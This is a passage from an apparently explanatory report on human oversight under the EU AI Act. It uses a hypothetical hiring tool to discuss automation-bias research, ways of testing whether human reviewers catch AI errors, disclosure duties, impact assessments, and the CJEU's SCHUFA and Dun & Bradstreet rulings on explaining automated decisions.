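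That protects recruiters from a fine under the Act, but their employer can still discipline the person identified in the log if a discriminatory rejection embarrasses the company. It also doesn't make compensation easy for the applicant. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have adapted court procedure to the difficulty of proving what an AI system did, but the Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* finds no successor. The paper argues that until late 2027 contracts, if anything, will determine whether a human can really take over from the system.

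The criticism of Article 14 applies more strongly to the gaps in deployers' duties than to the duties placed on providers. Providers know the system best, so it is reasonable to make them design it for oversight and warn about its limits. But the employer sets the number of applications and the targets, which the Act addresses directly only through the phrase "necessary support" in Article 26(2). An authority could interpret that phrase to include adequate time. It could then ask the employer for the number of rejections, the hours set aside for reviewing them and how often recruiters disagreed with the tool.

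## Whether human overseers catch errors, and how to test it

Recruiters may confirm the tool's mistakes even when their employer gives them enough time and authority. Researchers test for this by giving people advice they know is wrong and counting how often people follow it. Some people accept wrong advice from a machine (automation bias), while others reject good advice because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion).

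### Experiments in hiring and lending

The experiment closest to the hiring example comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more money if they picked someone who had done well.

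About a third of the professionals decided without AI ratings. Another third saw ratings from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw ratings from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI treated men and women about equally, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove their bias over nationality. The Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

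Yet the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, little more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals lost most of the benefit of the AI's predictions, and their choices still reflected some of its discrimination.

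In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they had put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

An American experiment found people far more willing to follow AI recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. Participants picked three of five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. The University of Washington (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that they followed severely biased recommendations about 90 per cent of the time.

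The difference in study design probably explains much of the gap between 55 and 90 per cent. Wilson's candidates were equally qualified, so nothing in the CVs gave participants a reason to disagree with the AI. Gaudeul's professionals saw applicants who differed in age, education and interview score, and they had opinions about all three. If a hiring tool discriminates only when applicants are equally good, a recruiter who reviews one application at a time will probably never notice, because each recommendation looks defensible. To detect the discrimination, somebody has to compare rejection rates between groups.

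### Wrong advice given to experts

Doctors follow wrong advice too, even in their own speciality. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

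| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez cautions that the effect may be smaller in a real clinic, because the experiment had an unrealistically high error rate and no patient depended on the result. The experiment's age matters less than usual, since the researchers only pretended to use an AI.

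The absence of a warning can also mislead people. Sánchez also reports on ten readers from Britain's National Health Service who examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without prompts to 39 per cent with them. Because the hiring tool warns recruiters about unreadable CVs, they may similarly assume that it has properly read any application without a warning.

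Other experiments have found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) recorded 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses by pathologists and found that accuracy fell after AI help in only 32, or 0.6 per cent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images on their own and then saw an AI's estimate. The AI's advice led them to change their minds about whether the share was above 25 per cent in only 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, about 7 per cent of all assessments.

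These percentages look small partly because they include all the cases in which the AI was right. The lung system was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 cases, and the pathologists adopted its error in 12 of those, or one in ten. The hiring tool's 4.4 per cent error rate can mislead in the same way. Recruiters who confirmed every recommended rejection without reading the applications would be right more than 95 per cent of the time but would miss every wrongly rejected applicant.

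Automation bias also varies with who is tested. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, an estimated 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of the public followed it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. Indifference to the answer may explain much of the measured bias, but not all of it, because the radiologists in Dratsch's study showed the bias when reading mammograms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the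 interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

Good overseers may also lose their skill. When experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because the study compared only two three-month periods and something else may have changed between them. If the effect is real, a recruiter who passed an oversight test in the tool's first month might fail it a year later.

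### Whether people and AI do better together

Results vary so much between experiments that it helps to pool them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with AI systems that are now outdated. It reports results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

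The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find studies and extract their results, and so far it covers 420 papers. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 effects allow the second comparison. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so some individual figures may be wrong, but the agreement with the earlier analysis makes the overall result more credible.

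The 2024 analysis also found that the combination beat both partners when the person was better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues illustrates this with the same screen design in two tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
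| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who knew birds could tell when the AI was wrong, but people who were bad at spotting fake reviews could not, and they overruled the AI in the wrong cases. The AI Act requires overseers to be competent but does not require them to be better at the task than the system, and people who are better will be harder to find as AI improves.

Experts can also fail to use good advice. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

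Article 14 is about more than average accuracy. A recruiter who overrules the tool ten times, wrongly in seven cases and rightly in three, lowers overall accuracy. If those three corrections prevented unlawful discrimination, the employer might still reasonably prefer to keep the recruiter.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent without it. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women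 without cancer.

Sánchez reports that the AI also cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76), but the difference could be due to chance.

Several features of the task help explain why this worked. The AI and the radiologists had different jobs. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software sent mammograms with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. It also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University. A radiologist can check a marked area quickly by looking at it, whereas a recruiter who wants to check a score of 34 has to read the whole application. *AutoAnalysis* found that dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, though this doesn't show that the division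 caused them.

Radiologists can also reliably find out who was right, because a biopsy settles whether a suspicious area is cancer, and the cancers that screening missed are mostly found later. Employers have no such check on their rejections. Mammography AI is accurate, too. In a British test of a different system, made by Google, on 115,973 mammograms, the AI alone found 54.1 per cent of cancers and the first human reader found 43.7 per cent, though the AI raised slightly more false alarms (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*).

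The trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and AI, so it does not show that radiologists catch the AI's errors. Together they still missed nearly a fifth of cancers, and in some of those cases a single radiologist may have trusted a low risk score. Automation bias can exist even in a system that performs better overall.

The most important difference from the hiring example is that a radiologist looked at every mammogram, so nobody received an all-clear from the AI alone. The Swedish programme saved work by dropping many second readings. An employer whose recruiters read each application only once cannot save work this way. It could copy the Swedish design by having one recruiter read all 20,000 applications and a second read those the tool rates as promising, but this would take more time than working without the tool.

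### Remedies that researchers have measured

Training is the most obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is discouraging. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for their reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, but it does show that 20 hours of training did not prevent the planted errors from lowering doctors'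 scores.

Warnings attached to each case did better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors again judged six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its answer to each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light averaged ratings from three other AI models, so it worked as a second opinion. In recruitment, three models might share a bias against career breaks, and a green light would then make recruiters more confident in a wrong rejection.

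Hiding the AI's advice at first is meant to make people think for themselves. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors got an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, so the advice can still help when it is hidden at first. But bad advice can still mislead people who have formed their own view. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct ones.

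A more radical version hides the AI's advice. In another Swedish mammography study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a case to joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This found more cancers than standard double reading. An employer could likewise send every disagreement between a recruiter and the hiring tool to a second recruiter, but again somebody would first have to read each application.

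*Stuck on Suggestions* also provides indirect evidence on forced delays, because it tested time pressure. The experts abandoned correct judgements at a similar rate with and without a time limit, around 7 per cent, but their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. A recruitment screen that blocks the "confirm" button for 30 seconds might make mistakes less severe without making them rarer, which would achieve little when the decision is whether to reject or advance someone.

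Telling people how their decisions turned out may help more. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence that humans and AI performed better together when participants received this feedback. In Wilson's hiring experiment, bias fell by 13 per cent when participants began with an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice. Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists still dispute how well that test predicts behaviour.

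### Awareness is only part of the problem

These results support the main legal criticism of the Act's approach, set out by Laux and Ruschemeier. Article 14 requires only awareness of automation bias, and awareness does little about most of its causes. Besides workload and screen design, psychologists point to task difficulty and whether the person is accountable for the result.

An organisation can also discourage overseers from disagreeing with a system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that recommends decisions to caseworkers, who have the final say. A participant in the study pointed out that caseworkers may be short of time, and that if they depart from a recommendation they may have to justify it in a report, which quality assurance staff then check.

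Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning alone would not satisfy the Act, because a provider that never checks whether its warning has any effect cannot know whether oversight is effective. They also argue that employers share the awareness duty through Article 26. This seems right, but the Act doesn't expressly say so, and an employer facing a fine would contest it.

Focusing on one bias can cause a different problem. A provider worried about liability could design its tool to express doubt about everything, so that overseers overrule it more often. This would reduce the provider's liability risk, but the additional mistakes would harm the employer and the applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted this because they preferred human errors to a shift of power to machines.

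They also identify a gap in the Article 6(3) exemption. One of its conditions depends on proper human review, which may not be an effective safeguard if reviewers tend to follow the tool.

Automation bias is difficult to prove afterwards. One wrong rejection doesn't prove it, because the recruiter might have made the same mistake without the AI system. Laux and Ruschemeier think that expert witnesses are the most practical source of evidence. An expert could examine the instructions recruiters received and the times in the log. A string of four-second confirmations would suggest that a recruiter was accepting the system's recommendations without checking them.

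People can disagree about what the right decision was even when the log is complete. Suppose a provider promises that the selection rate for women will be at least 80 per cent of the rate for men, but the tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men. The ratio is 75 per cent, which breaks the provider's rule. An overseer might still consider the selection fair, and the rule is not part of EU discrimination law.

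The GDPR's limits on automated decisions add to the employer's risk. In its SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the final decision depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that those limits can apply even to an organisation that meets the Act's oversight requirements. An employer whose recruiters confirm nearly all of the system's recommendations would face the greatest risk.

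### Green's critique and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting a tool that nobody would let decide alone by pointing to the official who reviews its output, then blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, with both subject to public review before the agency goes ahead.

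The hiring example shows how this could happen. Suppose that recruiters working without the tool would have rejected 200 of the 2,000 suitable applicants. The tool recommends rejecting 800 of them, and the recruiters who review its recommendations overturn 480 of those rejections. Oversight corrects most of the tool's mistakes, but 320 suitable applicants are still rejected. That is 120 more than without the tool, even though the employer can truthfully say that a human reviews every rejection.

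Two replies to Green's argument accept most of it. An article in The Parliament Magazine notes that oversight sometimes works, as when British child welfare experts corrected wrong algorithmic advice and drivers intervened when an autonomous car got into danger. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard a poor algorithm, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked, and it calls for the Act to make tests of oversight compulsory. In a policy brief on the draft Act, Walter (2023) similarly argued that organisations should use human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that particular case.

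Besides human oversight under Article 14, the Act requires providers to manage risks, test accuracy and examine their data. It relies on oversight mainly for the risks that remain. This weakens the charge that oversight replaces proper scrutiny of the system, but doesn't fully answer it, because the provider may count on oversight to make the remaining risk acceptable. If nobody has measured how many errors the overseers catch, the provider is guessing that oversight reduces the risk enough. The Swedish screening programme did test its arrangement, in a large trial against the method it was meant to replace.

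### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking whether oversight meets the Act's requirements. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Researchers can also watch overseers at work for a set period and count how many of the system's errors the overseers detect and correct.

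A checklist takes little effort and gives the same result whoever fills it in, but oversight can fail even when every item is met. The 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial, for example, would have passed the items on training and awareness. It is also hard to know when a checklist is complete. Langer and colleagues point out that it could also cover the overseer's particular skills or the maximum length of a shift.

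An empirical test measures whether overseers catch errors, but it takes more resources. It requires people who know how to run and interpret experiments, and a small company may have none. Results from one setting may not apply to another, because watching an autonomous vehicle for hours requires constant attention, while reviewing job applications requires judgement about fairness. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, since a system update or a change of staff could make the result out of date.

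Both methods need a standard to measure against, and for some requirements none exists. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without a clear standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could argue afterwards that its own was the best possible. They suggest combining the methods, for example by requiring an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would be too lenient for the hiring tool, because a checklist is most misleading when it gives a clear pass. A tool that affects thousands of applicants a year should have at least one empirical test, whatever the checklist shows.

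The employer can easily get a first indication from its log. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes monitoring how often officials override an AI, and treats overrides that never happen, or seem random, as evidence that there is no meaningful oversight. But the employer cannot tell from the override rate whether the overrides were correct. A recruiter could reopen 4.4 per cent of rejections, exactly the tool's error rate, and still have picked the wrong ones.

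### A test with planted errors

The employer could test whether recruiters catch the tool's errors by planting applications that it knows the tool has wrongly rejected. For example, it can take the old applications of 500 staff who went on to do the job well, change the names and dates, and run them through the tool. If the tool rejects 40 per cent of suitable applicants, it will wrongly reject about 200 of these. The employer then mixes them with the real rejections and counts how many of the planted applications the recruiters reopen.

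Suppose they reopen 120 of the 200, a detection rate of 60 per cent. A different set of 200 would have given a slightly different result, so the employer should also calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200) = 0.60 ± 0.07

The true rate is therefore probably between about 53 and 67 per cent. The tool recommends rejecting 800 suitable people a year. At a rate of 60 per cent, the recruiters would rescue 480 of them and miss 320. Across the whole interval, they would miss between about 266 and 374.

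This assumes that recruiters review every rejection. If they read only the applications near the cut-off and a random tenth of the others, they would see about 530 of the 800 errors, catching about 318 and missing 482. To estimate the share of all errors caught, the employer therefore has to multiply the detection rate by the share of errors that reviewers see.

The average can also hide large differences between people. Suppose four recruiters each reviewed 50 of the planted applications and reopened 45, 40, 25 and 10. Together they caught 120 of the 200, but an application's chance of being reopened ranged from 20 to 90 per cent depending on the recruiter. With differences this large, four recruiters are too few to predict how a fifth would perform, and the calculated interval is too narrow.

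#### False overrides

A recruiter who reopened every rejection would catch all 200 planted errors, but the tool would serve no purpose. The employer therefore needs to measure how often recruiters reopen correct rejections too. If they reopen 5 per cent of these, they will reopen 860 of the 17,200 applications from unsuitable people each year, in addition to the 480 from suitable people. Only about 36 per cent of the reopened applications would be from suitable people.

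Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each mistake. A second look at an unsuitable applicant might take ten minutes, so 860 of them would take about 143 hours. Many employers would accept this to rescue 480 good candidates. A hospital might not accept the same trade-off, because a false override there could mean withholding the right treatment.

#### Rare errors

People tend to overlook what they rarely encounter, so the planted errors should not be much more common than real ones. Adding 200 wrong rejections over a year would raise their share from 4.4 to about 5.5 per cent, which recruiters would hardly notice. If the employer put all 200 into a single batch of 400 files, at least half the batch would be wrong. The recruiters would soon become suspicious, and the measured detection rate would probably be too high.

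There is no perfect way to test whether people catch very rare errors. If a medical system made one mistake in 10,000 cases, a hospital would have to wait for two million cases to see 200 real mistakes. Planting errors is the only practical way to test its staff, but planting enough to be useful makes errors far more common than usual, so the hospital should treat the result as the best performance it can expect.

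Small groups raise a similar difficulty. If only 30 of the 200 planted applications come from career changers and the recruiters reopen 12, the rate for that group is 40 per cent, with an interval from about 22 to 58 per cent. That is too wide for the employer to tell whether recruiters treat career changers worse. It would need more planted applications from career changers. Its successful staff may be a poor source of these, because earlier recruiters had already liked them enough to hire them. A panel that judges unusual applications without seeing the tool's score would be a better source.

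#### Reviewers who know about the test

People work more carefully when they think that someone is checking. Secret testing would avoid this but would damage trust, and staff representatives might object. Airports have a workable compromise in which software projects fictional weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, and screeners know that this happens but not when. The employer could tell recruiters that some applications are planted, but not say in advance which ones.

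The log can show whether the test changed the recruiters' behaviour. If they normally spend four seconds on a rejection but spent three minutes on each during the test, the 60 per cent measures their work under observation, and their usual rate is probably much lower. A carelessly planted application can also give the test away, for example by naming a company that closed years ago.

Afterwards, the employer should show the recruiters which planted applications they missed. This gives them the feedback that the Italian and German professionals lacked, and reviewing all 200 at five minutes each takes less than 17 hours. The employer should not use the results to discipline individuals, or recruiters will reopen doubtful applications to protect themselves.

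The Act sets no minimum detection rate, so nobody can say whether catching 60 per cent of errors counts as effective oversight. The draft oversight standard has a clause on testing for automation bias that might eventually settle this. Until then, an employer that has measured its recruiters' detection rate can at least compare it with the share of suitable applicants they reject when they work without the tool.

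## What workers and affected people must be told

If recruiters catch 60 per cent of the hiring tool's wrong rejections, 320 suitable applicants a year are still rejected. They can contest the decision only if they know that a tool screened them and can find out why it scored them low. The software firm must describe its tool in a public database, but the employer must provide any information addressed to an individual applicant.

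### Notice to workers

Article 26(7) requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the employer must tell them that they will be subject to the system, but need not tell them what it is for or how often it makes mistakes. The paragraph does not give workers a right to be consulted or a veto. Where EU or national law already has procedures for informing workers, the employer must follow them.

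The hiring tool fits this provision badly because most applicants are not yet the employer's workers. Under it, the employer must notify only those applicants who already work there and want a different post. The recruiters are workers, but it is unclear whether they are "subject to" the tool or merely use it. If managers can see in the log that O-12 confirmed a rejection after four seconds, the recruiters have a good argument that they are subject to it too. Telling them would take the employer almost no effort.

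Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or adopt laws that protect workers better than the Act does. In Germany, for example, guidelines for selecting applicants need the works council's consent, even when AI helps to draw them up. A works council with that power can ask for error rates, which Article 26(7) does not require employers to disclose.

### Notice to people subject to a decision

Job applicants rely on Article 26(11) for the right to be told that a high-risk AI system is being used on them. It covers Annex III systems that make decisions about people or assist in making them, so an employer must inform applicants even if the tool only makes recommendations. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only through Annex I, such as AI in a medical device. For law enforcement, the Act refers to a separate directive on police data, which lets member states delay or withhold information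 to protect an investigation.

The paragraph sets no time, form or detailed content for the notice. Recital 93 adds that the deployer should state the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and mention the right to an explanation. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties, so some employers will probably do no more than add one sentence about "AI-supported selection" to their privacy notice.

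A useful notice would name the tool and reach people before they apply. Applicants who know in advance that the software handles two-column CVs poorly can send a single-column one, but if they find out after being rejected, they can only complain.

### The public database

Article 49 requires the software firm to register itself and its hiring tool in an EU database before selling the tool. The Commission runs the database, and Article 71 makes most of it public. The entry must describe the tool's purpose, the data it uses and its basic logic, and include the instructions for use. An applicant could therefore read the same error rates as the employer, if the firm put them in the instructions.

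Public authorities must also register their own use of Annex III systems. If a city council finds that the hiring tool is missing from the database, it must not use the tool and must inform the provider or distributor (Article 26(8)). The council's entry links to the tool's entry and summarises the council's impact assessments.

The public cannot see several kinds of use:

- Private employers do not have to register their use, although recital 131 lets them do so voluntarily.
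- Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open.
- Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

The first gap matters most for the hiring example. Someone who applies to a private company can find the instructions for registered hiring tools, but she also needs to know which tool the company used, and Article 26(11) does not clearly require the company to tell her.

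### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess, before they start using a system, how it could affect people's fundamental rights. As the duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring and for life or health insurance, a city council that buys the hiring tool must write an assessment and an ordinary company that buys the same tool need not. The council would have to describe:

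- the recruitment process in which it will use the tool
- how long and how often it will use the tool, for example every October for graduate recruitment
- the groups likely to be affected, such as applicants over 50
- the specific risks to those groups, taking account of the instructions for use
- how it will carry out human oversight
- what it will do if a risk materialises, including who is responsible and how people can complain

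How well the council can describe the risks depends on the provider's information. If the provider left figures for older applicants out of the instructions because it did not consider them "appropriate", the council will have to test the tool itself or describe the risks in general terms. In similar cases, the council may also reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. That is sensible when two councils are recruiting for similar posts, but a provider's standard text will not show how many minutes a particular council gives its recruiters.

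The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment applies to the first use of the system, and the deployer must update the assessment when something in it changes. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority but need not wait for approval. The public sees only the summary in the EU database, and only if the deployer is a public authority, so a bank's assessment of its credit scoring system goes only to the market surveillance authority.

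Many of these deployers must also carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR. The private employer in the hiring example most likely must too, because that article covers extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions. Under the original AI Act, the fundamental rights assessment was to "complement" the data protection one. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) now lets deployers cross-reference the data protection assessment or copy the relevant parts into the fundamental rights assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but it could tempt deployers to answer a question about discrimination with a passage about data security.

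The AI Office must provide a questionnaire for the assessment, and the amendment requires it to allow such cross-references where relevant. Only a draft exists so far, and the Commission is taking comments on it until 15 January 2027. The final wording will matter because deployers must submit the completed form to the authority, and few will volunteer more than it requires.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

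Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. Each of its conditions limits who can use it.

The deployer must have based the decision on the output of an Annex III system other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision can qualify even if a human took part. For example, a recruiter's rejection of an applicant after seeing a score of 34 qualifies. But if the tool recommended advancing an applicant who then failed the interview, the employer could argue that the rejection had another basis.

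The decision must have legal effects or affect the person similarly significantly, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the wording is "they consider", applicants do not have to prove discrimination before asking whether it happened. A rejected applicant can cite the right to equal treatment or the freedom to choose an occupation.

The deployer must explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". If the main element was a score below 60, the better reading is that the employer must also explain what mainly produced the score. Giving only the score would technically answer the question, but nobody can dispute a bare number, and Recital 171 says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Article 13 does not clearly oblige the software firm to tell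 the employer what produced the score, so the employer should secure that information in the contract.

EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR is the first place to look.

### The older rights in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to learn that such a decision exists and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data,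 must provide this information.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Any automated processing of personal data | Most high-risk systems in Annex III |
| Human involvement | None, or too little to matter | Any amount |
| What the person learns | The logic, significance and envisaged consequences | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision |
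| Right to contest and to involve a human | Yes | Not in Article 86 |
| Time limit for the reply | One month, or up to three for complex requests | None stated |

Article 86 therefore fills a gap for people whose case a human actually considered. An applicant cannot tell whether the recruiter read her application, so she should ask under both the AI Act and the GDPR. Whoever made the decision, she can also request a copy of her personal data under the general part of Article 15 of the GDPR. That data includes her score of 34 and the log entries about her.

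The scope of Article 86 depends on what counts as an automated decision, a term the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted more broadly than many companies expected.

### SCHUFA and when a score is a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency. It predicts whether people will repay their debts by comparing them with others who share certain characteristics, and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong.

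SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, calling these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

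In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held, after examining the three conditions in Article 22 of the GDPR, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The score affected OQ significantly because, as the German court had found, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

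The Court was also concerned that people might get no explanation of their score if only the bank were treated as making a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Treating the score itself as a decision solves this problem. It also makes the score unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law on scoring supplied a valid exception, which the Wiesbaden court had already seriously doubted.

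According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, the outcome depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score would not be a decision if a lender gave it little weight.

The number of confirmations cannot show whether the hiring tool is making the decisions. A perfect recruiter who read every application would confirm 17,200 of the 18,000 recommended rejections, or 95.6 per cent, because that many are correct. A recruiter who read nothing would confirm all 18,000. Both would agree with the tool "in almost all cases", but only the recruiter who read nothing would be letting it decide. A court would have to look at how the recruiters worked, and the four seconds in the log would be better evidence than the confirmation rate.

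If the software firm only processes applications on the employer's instructions, the employer is the controller and cannot refer the applicant to another company for an explanation. If the firm sold scores from its own database of candidates to many employers, its position would be much closer to SCHUFA's, and it might have to explain the scores itself.

### Dun & Bradstreet and what an explanation must contain

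In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose more than it already had because the information was a trade secret.

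In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had broken the law. CK had learned little except that the agency had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The ruling became final, but the agency sent nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged the city's decision in court.

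The Vienna administrative court then appointed an expert to help determine exactly what information the agency had to give CK. The expert proposed that she receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also proposed that the agency list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. There was reason to check it, because the information CK had already received suggested very good credit, although the operator had turned her down for bad credit.

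In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) GDPR creates "a genuine right to an explanation". The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The controller must provide it even if the processing is complicated.

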